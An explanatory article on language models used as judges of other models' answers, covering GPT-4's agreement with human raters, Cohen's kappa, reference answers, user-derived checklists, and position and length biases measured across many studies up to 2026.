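# Language-model judges guided by users' checklists, and the biases of GPT-4 as a judge

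## How a language model grades answers

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. Researchers use LLM judges to compare chatbots and to supply the reward signal when they train new ones. From 2023 the usual judge was OpenAI's GPT-4. It was fast and cheap, and its verdicts often matched people's, but they also shifted with things that have little to do with quality, such as the answers' order or length. One proposed remedy is to give the judge a checklist of separate criteria drawn from what real users asked for or complained about.

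### Why open-ended answers are hard to grade

A few lines of code can mark a multiple-choice question against an answer key, but a question like "Why are almost all boats white?" has no key because many different paragraphs would answer it well. The older workaround was to count how much of the wording of a human-written reference answer appeared in the machine's answer. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known measures of this kind, come from translation and summarisation, where a good output can't differ as much from the reference.

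Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed that word overlap is a poor measure of the quality of longer answers. They took questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and scored answers with ROUGE-L, which rewards the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A baseline that simply repeated the question five times scored 20.0, while RAG, a system that looks up documents before writing, scored 16.1. Their own system scored 24.4, against 21.2 for human-written answers. Yet when people compared the two, 68% of the ratings favoured the human answer and 14% the machine's.

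Human grading is slow and expensive. The annotators in that experiment needed about two minutes per pair and often did not know the subject. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, noted that a researcher can rarely recruit the same raters again to repeat a study. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated annotators with OpenAI's models and paid $6 per thousand judgements, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost.

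In March 2023, the developers of an open chatbot called Vicuna had GPT-4 give marks out of 10 to chatbots' answers to 80 questions. They reported that Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, but called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" (Vicuna Team, 2023). Several of the same people then studied the method more carefully. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. The researchers expected a strong chat model to grade somewhat like a person because developers had already trained such models on human feedback. On their questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

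A language model's scores can match human ratings much more closely than word-overlap metrics do. On news summaries, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation with human ratings of 0.514 for GPT-4 and 0.165 for ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. In software engineering, however, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that older metrics roughly matched LLM judges on generated code and clearly beat them on written summaries of code, though even there the older metrics' correlations stayed below 0.5.

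"GPT-4" in this literature covers several models. Zheng and colleagues used the March 2023 version of the original model for their published examples, while later work often used GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, or GPT-4o, from May 2024. A measurement on one of these need not hold for another, and far stronger judges are now in use. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels record objective correctness. GPT-4o matched the label on 66.7% of items and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on 95.6%. By October 2026 Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, were using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, a still later generation. Results from the GPT-4 family still help identify which errors to look for, but they are a poor guide to how large those errors are today.

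### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge compares two answers to the same request and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. The user's question follows, then answer A and answer B. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for A, B or a tie, which a program collects. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes variants that remove the tie option or split it into "both good" and "both bad".

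In **direct scoring** the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. Zheng and colleagues kept the same six factors and asked for a number from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues were more careful. They asked about one quality at a time, such as the coherence of a summary, with a definition and a scale from 1 to 5, and had the model write out its own evaluation steps before filling in the score. They also ran into a practical nuisance: the judge kept returning the same whole number, so many summaries tied. Their fix was to weight each possible score by the probability that the model would give it:

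score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

GPT-4 did not provide the probability of each score, so the researchers sampled it 20 times and used the frequencies instead. If 12 samples give a summary a 4 and 8 give it a 3, its final score is 3.6.

**Grading against a reference** adds a reference answer to the judge's prompt. It matters most in mathematics, where Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could accept wrong answers to problems it was able to solve. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when it solved a problem about the total price of some books on its own. When it was shown two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the sum, arrived at $295 and declared that answer correct. Across 20 judgements on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then pasting that solution into the prompt as the reference,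 cut it to 3. The method works only for questions with one right answer, or close to it.

Comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190 judgements per question, whereas scoring each model's answer separately takes 20. But direct scores can miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to change more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced.

Researchers usually turn pairwise verdicts into a **win rate**, the percentage of comparisons a model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, does this. The tested model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities times 100, so an average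 of 0.6 becomes 60%. A baseline compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. A model's win rate always depends on the baseline and the judge.

### A cover letter, and the missing standard

Suppose a user pastes in a CV and asks for a cover letter for a bookkeeping job at a small charity. Model A produces 420 words that go through every post on the CV and praise the charity's mission. Model B produces 170 words with two relevant facts, a start date and a polite close. A researcher puts the request and both letters into the default pairwise prompt. The judge outputs that both letters are professional and relevant, that A is more detailed and enthusiastic, and that A is better, which counts as a win for Model A.

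The user might well have sent B, perhaps because the application form allows 200 words or because the user can't stand gushing letters. The request mentions neither reason, and the judge's prompt doesn't include anything about what this user values. It lists six factors without ranking them or explaining what "helpful" means for this job. Two of its instructions even conflict here, since "level of detail" favours A while the warning about length is meant to stop A from winning on bulk. The judge therefore has to supply its own standard. Zheng and colleagues came close to saying this when they found that GPT-4's direct scores lined up with its pairwise verdicts and concluded that it has "a relatively stable internal rubric", though a stable rubric can still be wrong for the person who asked.

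Asgari and colleagues measured what such a default standard can let through. They wrote up security problems in invented cloud systems, so they knew which reports had left a problem out. When they asked for an overall verdict with no checklist, Sonnet 5.5 passed every incomplete report, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. All three are current models, and they passed these reports because nobody had asked them to check for completeness.

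A rubric, meaning any written grading standard, is the obvious way to fill the gap. A checklist is a rubric made of separate items, often yes/no questions. The scoring prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) includes an instruction to work "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". If the judge complies, whoever wrote the rubric sets the standard, so the choice of writer matters a good deal.

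*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes construction by human experts, by models, and by the two together. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also counts users as a source, as well as the judge itself. For the cover letter, the items might look like this:

| Who supplies the item | Example |
|---|---|
| A model | Does the letter open with an engaging first sentence? |
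| An expert, here a recruiter | Does the letter address each requirement in the job advert? |
| The user | Is the letter under 200 words? Does it avoid flattery? |

Only the last row belongs to a user-derived checklist. Some tools let people write such items directly, as *iRULER* (2026) does for feedback on writing, and other researchers extract them from complaints in past conversations. This example shows why it helps to ask the user, since neither the model nor the recruiter could have known about the word limit. But a user's list may be short or vague, or omit errors the user cannot spot, such as a wrong claim about accounting rules. The 2025 survey warns that when a generated rubric omits an important requirement or includes an irrelevant one, the final score can mislead even though the written feedback reads well. This warning applies to checklists from every source.

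### Random error and bias

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they lean in one direction. If a judge reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random, a model that deserves a win rate of w will get 0.75w + 0.25(1 − w), which is 0.25 + 0.5w. A model that deserves 60% gets 55%, and one that deserves 70% gets 60%. The gap between them halves, but their order stays the same. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues reversed a quarter of the simulated preferences when producing training data, to imitate the inconsistency of human raters. They left that noise out when ranking models because it does not change the rankings. The chance variation from which questions end up in the test shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 805 independent win-or-lose comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, and four times as many comparisons would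 halve it.

Bias is error that is consistently in one direction. Suppose Models A and B write equally good letters, but A's are always longer, and the judge's length bias adds 8 percentage points to A's win rate. A will win about 58% of the comparisons whether there are 805 or 80,500, and the larger test will only make that wrong figure look more certain.

Three biases come up again and again with LLM judges:

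- Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.
- Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour a longer answer beyond what its quality warrants.
- Self-preference is a tendency to favour text by the judge model itself beyond its quality. Family preference extends this to models from the same developer.

Researchers can turn position bias into something close to random error by randomizing the order of the answers, as AlpacaEval does. Randomizing doesn't remove biases related to length or authorship, because an answer has the same length and author wherever it appears.

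Running a judge again is a poor way to find bias. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts every time. Two of their 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a milder form of this bias. Their verdicts barely changed from run to run, but when the researchers showed them every pair in both orders, Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%, compared with 50% for a judge with no position bias.

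### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers compare its verdicts with people's. Exact agreement is the share of items on which the two match. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two raters who paid no attention to the answers would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

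A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement is the share of items to which the judge gives a verdict multiplied by the share to which the human gives it, summed over all possible verdicts. If both pass half of all letters, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If both pass roughly 85% of letters, chance agreement rises to about 75%, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40. A judge that passes every letter will agree with a human who passes 85% of them on 85% of letters, but its kappa will be zero.

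Raw agreement also exceeds kappa in published results. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable dynamics in AI, the judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Kappa was 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the difference to one dominant rating category.

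Kappa is also limited because it counts a false accept, where the judge passes something that should fail, the same as a false reject, where the judge fails something that should pass. A judge that passes bad cover letters can therefore have the same kappa as one that rejects good ones, though the difference would matter a lot to an applicant.

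## How often judges agree with people

### GPT-4 and its first human raters

The most quoted figure about LLM judges is that GPT-4 agrees with people "over 80%" of the time. It comes from Zheng and colleagues, who had six chatbots answer MT-Bench's 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and the humanities. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in conversation. The researchers recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the researchers recorded a tie when its verdicts conflicted.

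They defined agreement as the chance that a randomly chosen judge and rater, or two different raters, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it first for all votes, including ties, and then for only the comparisons in which both sides named a winner. Random guessing would score 33% in the first case, which has three possible verdicts, and 50% in the second. They did the same with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters had asked the questions themselves.

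| Who is compared | All votes | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn: GPT-4 and raters | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, first turn: two raters | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, second turn: GPT-4 and raters | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, second turn: two raters | 67% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and voters | 64% | 87% |

The "over 80%" figure comes from the right-hand column. For the first turn, that column counts only 859 of the 1,343 votes, leaving out more than a third. The published counts imply that GPT-4 and the raters agreed on only about a third of the omitted votes.

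Leaving out ties also makes weaker judges look closer to GPT-4. With ties excluded, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with the Arena voters on 83% and 84% of comparisons, close to GPT-4's 87%. Over all votes, they agreed on 54% and 53%, compared with 64% for GPT-4. The two weaker judges often changed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, so many of their comparisons were counted as ties and left out of the higher figures.

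GPT-4 agreed with the first-turn raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge than they were. A judge can exceed the raters' agreement rate just by siding with the majority, which is how Zheng and colleagues interpret their result. If nine people in ten prefer answer A, two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks A will agree with 90% of people.

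Agreement also varied considerably around the average, depending on which chatbots were compared. Excluding ties, it was about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better. The lower figure applies to anyone choosing between two similar models.

When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. I would not rely much on these numbers, because a fluent explanation can persuade people whether or not it is right.

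The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own tend to approve it even when it is wrong. The MT-Bench raters should have been less prone to this because they voted before seeing GPT-4's verdict.

### Twenty-one judges on the same votes

In June 2026 Norman and colleagues published a much larger comparison, with 21 judges from nine providers and three benchmarks. They used 2,391 comparisons with expert votes from MT-Bench, 350 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer from RewardBench. The judges made about 541,000 judgments. The researchers compared roughly 120,000 of these with labels and used the rest, which were repeats and reversed orders, to test the judges' consistency and bias. For several newer models they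 switched off or restricted the step-by-step reasoning that normally precedes an answer, so those judges might do better in ordinary use.

| Judge | MT-Bench: exact agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: exact agreement | JudgeBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
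| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its exact agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for three balanced verdicts. They argue that exact agreement of 80% to 85% therefore corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But with that level of chance agreement, exact agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.775.

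The two figures may not match because exact agreement leaves out every item that the human rater called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include ties. If chance agreement is one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 implies that it agreed with people on 0.511 × 2/3 + 1/3 of all items, or about 67%. This is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for the original GPT-4 with ties included.

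By this estimate, including ties accounts for about half of Gemini's 34-point gap, and chance accounts for the rest. GPT-4o's gap splits in much the same way, with an implied agreement of 63% over all items. The exact split depends on how common ties were. Gemini's published figures would also fit if people tied on about 15% of items and Gemini never did, but then agreement over all items would be closer to 72% and ties would explain about 13 points of the gap.

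When people preferred one answer, the judge picked the same one about five times in six, so a kappa of 0.5 doesn't mean that the judge picks the worse answer half the time. Much of the remaining disagreement is over pairs that people thought equal, and missing a tie is usually a less serious mistake than choosing the worse answer.

On JudgeBench, which has no tied labels, chance agreement explains the gap between raw agreement and kappa. If the two labels are equally common, GPT-4o's 66.7% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.33, close to the reported 0.309.

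### Preference and correctness

GPT-4o and the best judges are less than two points apart in exact agreement on MT-Bench but about 30 points apart on JudgeBench. The judges' rankings by kappa also differ between the two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth.

One likely reason is that MT-Bench's labels are opinions, and the raters often disagreed. If two raters agree on 81% of untied comparisons, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match individual votes only 81% to 89% of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread across comparisons. Judges scoring 83% to 85% are already in that range, so a better judge could not score much higher.

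*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem because its labels don't depend on anyone's taste. It takes hard questions with known answers from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark keeps only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair contains one of its correct answers and one of its wrong ones. Since the same model wrote both, a judge can't get far by recognising a better writer.

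They also scored judges more strictly than Norman and colleagues did in the figures above. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first, and 50.9% with a plainer prompt. The paper describes such results as barely better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge that guessed at random, separately for each order, would be right both times on only 25% of pairs.

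Judges that are good at identifying correct answers aren't necessarily good at predicting which answers people prefer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that seven of the recent judges it covers scored from 67% to 94% on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, but only from 59% to 66% on Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences on difficult questions. Kimi K3 had the highest JudgeBench score of the seven, 93.5%, and the lowest Arena-Expert score, 59.0%.

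### Grading what the judge cannot solve

It is tempting to assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the answers. Overall, the two abilities were close:

- GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly.
- Llama 3.1 405B solved 57.7% and judged 56.9% correctly.
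- Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 40.3% and judged 47.1% correctly.

GPT-4o was better at judging answers to mathematics questions than at solving the questions itself (75.0% against 58.9%), perhaps because a mistake in a written calculation is easy to spot. With coding questions, it was worse at judging than at solving (59.5% against 73.8%). These comparisons rest on only 56 mathematics questions and 42 coding questions.

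To reject a wrong answer, a judge often has to find the mistake in it, and a model that makes the same mistake itself is likely to miss it. When the researchers built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own right and wrong answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The high scores of 2026 judges also fit this explanation if those judges can now solve most of the questions. They would then do poorly again on harder questions, including those on which researchers most want to compare new models.

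A judge that is given a reference answer doesn't have to solve the question itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps and whether it matters who wrote the reference. They used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new business and finance questions, which took about an hour each to create. Six models answered all 200. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as correct or incorrect using a human-written solution, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear majority.

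They then compared the judges' verdicts with the analysts', separating questions that the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong. These are the kappas for GPT-4o in pairwise comparison:

| Reference in the prompt | All questions | GPT-4o had been right | GPT-4o had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

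GPT-4o's own answer appears to be a useful reference in the first column, but not in the last, which covers questions it couldn't solve. On those questions, its agreement with the analysts when it used its own answer was barely distinguishable from chance. Agreement fell from 0.28 without a reference to 0.14 with its own answer, but the drop may be noise, since the margins of error are about 0.15 and 0.17 either way, respectively. The rise to 0.80 with a human-written answer is far too large to be noise.

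This limits Zheng and colleagues' method of using the judge's own solution as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers in MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning categories were wrong or inconsistent. One was for the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). It contained a sign error, gave the area as 0 instead of 3, and concluded that there was no triangle. A judge that relies on this reference will mark down every correct answer.

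A correct reference helps the judge whether or not a person wrote it. In a further test, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers that people had confirmed were right, a difference too small to be conclusive. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Having an expert check a model's solution may therefore be enough, and should take less time than writing one.

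A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge, though less reliably than the paper's abstract suggests. When grading single answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it wrote itself. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56.

### Agreement with experts

Many professional questions have no single answer to put in the judge's prompt, but they still require knowledge that most raters lack. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The study used 25 instructions for each field, on topics such as food allergies, managing a disease, anxiety and depression. The experts and the LLM judges compared the same pairs of answers, first overall and then on specific points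 such as accuracy, clarity and how well the advice suited the individual.

Overall, the experts agreed with the judges 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Random choice between two answers would give 50%. If the experts and the judges each chose the two answers about equally often, these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.36 and 0.28. Both rates are well below the 85% from MT-Bench, but the questions, answers and raters all differ, so expertise may not account for the whole difference. The study is also small, and the models it used as judges are now old.

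Law offers some newer evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) covers

 the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model attempted. Experienced members of the chamber marked the written work, and *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* reports that another model's marks differed substantially from theirs. One exam can't support a title that broad, but it does show that a judge's record on general chat questions is no guide to how it will mark a legal judgment.

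*PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, compared three possible judges, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, with human experts before choosing one. Three legal experts graded answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. Gemini's scores correlated best with theirs, so it became the judge. A high correlation means that a judge ranks answers much as the experts do, but the judge can still give every answer too high a mark.

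Bavaresco (2025) compares 11 judges with human annotations on 20 datasets and describes the earlier evidence on judges' reliability as mixed.

### Whose agreement, and about what

Most of these raters were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked. One MT-Bench question, for example, requests a travel blog post. The graduate students who rated the answers didn't need the post and had no reader or deadline in mind, so they could judge which post was better written but not which one a particular person would have used.

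Chatbot Arena's voters asked their own questions, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often as it did with the MT-Bench raters. This is some evidence that the results aren't specific to hired raters. But voters comparing two anonymous chatbots may just be trying them out, and they vote before finding out whether the advice works.

What users want can also be hard to guess from the request. In *llm judges arent the shortcut you think* (2025), a search engineer recalls that people who searched Reddit for "cybertruck" wanted silly videos rather than reviews, and that Shopify's customers tended to click on plain or black clothing over flashier items. A judge would have no reason to assume either preference unless someone had studied the users and told it. The post also argues that the last 10% of disagreement with human labellers matters most. This is one practitioner's experience, but a judge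 can have high average agreement with people and still fail on exactly these cases.

People can also make the same mistakes as the judge. Tan and colleagues point out that on difficult questions, human raters may prefer an answer because it sounds plausible or is longer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that people rate longer summaries more highly, and report a similar preference in their four LLM judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies.

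A judge and a human rater agree more often when they share a bias. In the cover-letter example, a hired rater might well prefer the 420-word letter with its warm praise of the charity, as the judge did. Their agreement would count in the study as a success for the judge, even though the letter is too long for the form.

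## Swapping the order of the answers

The simplest test for position bias is to show a judge the same two answers twice, once in each order. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so a different verdict must come from the order or from chance. The test needs no human labels. As Zarei and colleagues point out, swapping two texts can't change which one is better, so a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong at least once.

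### Order effects in GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Zheng and colleagues ran a hard version of the test, using pairs of very similar answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, then had three judges compare each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
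| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The prompt already told the judges to ignore the order. With a shorter prompt that left out this warning and the request for an explanation, GPT-4 was consistent on 62.5% of the questions, only two questions fewer than with the full prompt. Claude-v1 had partly been favouring whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it tended to favour the answer shown second instead.

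GPT-4's explanations didn't reveal the problem. In one published example, it compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna about business etiquette in Japan, and its explanation for each order was plausible on its own. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 called that answer more detailed and praised its wider range of topics, such as dress code. When Vicuna's came first, GPT-4 praised Vicuna's answer for the same qualities, citing its advice on titles and eye contact.

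The order of the answers could also decide which chatbot won overall. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions, once with Vicuna's answers first and once with them second. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 51.3% when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second.

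The ChatGPT judge in that study, a version of GPT-3.5, strongly favoured the second slot, whereas GPT-3.5 had favoured the first in Zheng and colleagues' test. Differences in the prompts or the answers could explain this. Zarei and colleagues showed that changing the layout of the prompt can be enough to change which slot a judge favours. Their judges compared two summaries of a news article, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders of the summaries on 52% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. The judges favoured the slot next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, so the slot a judge favours in one setup is a poor guide to the one it will favour in another.

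### Flip rate and net bias

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. Net position bias is how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from 50%.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and always names a winner. On 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times. That answer appears once in each slot, so these pairs give each slot 70 wins. On 24 pairs the judge picks the first slot both times, giving that slot 48 more wins. On the other 6 it picks the second slot both times. The first slot therefore wins 118 of the 200 verdicts, or 59%. The flip rate is 30%, because the preferred answer changes with the order on 30 of the 100 pairs, and the net bias is 9 percentage points above an even split.

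A judge with almost no net bias may still give many verdicts that depend on the order. If the 30 flips had split evenly, 15 each way, the flip rate would still be 30% but the net bias would be zero. Without ties, the net bias is half the difference between the two kinds of flip, here (24 − 6) / 2 = 9 percentage points, so it can never be more than half the flip rate.

Small tests can't measure a modest preference for the answer in one position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. A judge with no such preference would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-4.1-mini's nearly half the time.

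### Close and equivalent answers

The order of the answers affects GPT-4's verdict most when they are close in quality. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, two chatbots of similar strength, its verdicts were consistent on 67.5% of questions, compared with 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Wang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4's verdicts conflicted on 46% of questions for Vicuna against ChatGPT, but on only 5% for Vicuna against the weaker Alpaca-13B. Consistency also varied with the type of question. In Zheng and colleagues' results, it was 86% for mathematics and coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities.

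The largest study of this relationship is *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which covers 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgements on MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Consistency rose steadily as the gap in quality between the two models widened, while the length of the answers made very little difference. Part of this result follows from how the study measured the quality gap. It used the judge's own win rates and counted each contradictory pair of verdicts as half a win for each model. A judge that contradicted itself on every pair would therefore give both models a 50% win rate, a gap of zero, however different they were. The comparisons with LLaMA-13B and Alpaca are less open to this objection, since there was other evidence that those models were weaker.

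Two answers can be close in quality without being similar in wording. Zarei and colleagues found that pairs of summaries were barely more alike when judges changed their verdict after the order was swapped than when they didn't, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868, out of a maximum of 1. Nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases of equal length, which left little room for a difference, but the result does mean that a text-similarity score won't identify the unreliable verdicts.

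A researcher can also give the judge two equally good answers. Exact copies are too easy a test. Zheng and colleagues' judges always called them a tie, and so did the three judges in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts. Usami, Hara and colleagues then built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same listed requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B chose the answer in the same position both times on 58 of the 60 pairs, Qwen2.5 14B on 32 and Qwen2.5 32B on 5.

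Qwen2.5 14B also preferred the same answer in both orders on another 27 pairs. Those preferences could reflect real differences outside the list of requirements, since nobody had independently confirmed that the answers were equally good. Computer code allows a stricter check. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of different-looking programs and ran them on every permitted input to confirm that they gave the same results. Three newer judges called every pair a tie in both orders. The programs were simple and the judges were told to disregard style, length and efficiency, so this is the most favourable case, and few requests to a chatbot are as narrow or have such a definite answer.

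### Repeatable verdicts can still be biased

Chance explains little of the effect of answer order on strong judges. Shi and colleagues gave judges each prompt three times, with the models' randomness set high enough for their verdicts to vary. GPT-4 returned its most common verdict 97% of the time. But when the order of the answers changed, it kept the same winner on only 82% of MT-Bench pairs and 83% of DevBench pairs.

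Norman and colleagues made both measurements on more recent judges. Their net bias is how far the first slot's win share is from 0.5 in either direction, so it doesn't show which slot a judge favoured. A repeatability of 1 means a judge gave the same verdicts on every run. They did not measure flips or repeatability for GPT-4o.

| Judge | Net bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
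|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study but had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Repeating a prompt can't reveal a bias towards one position, because the answers stay in the same order each time. Minimax M2.7 flipped nearly as often on MT-Bench but was much less repeatable, so chance probably accounts for more of its flips than of Qwen's.

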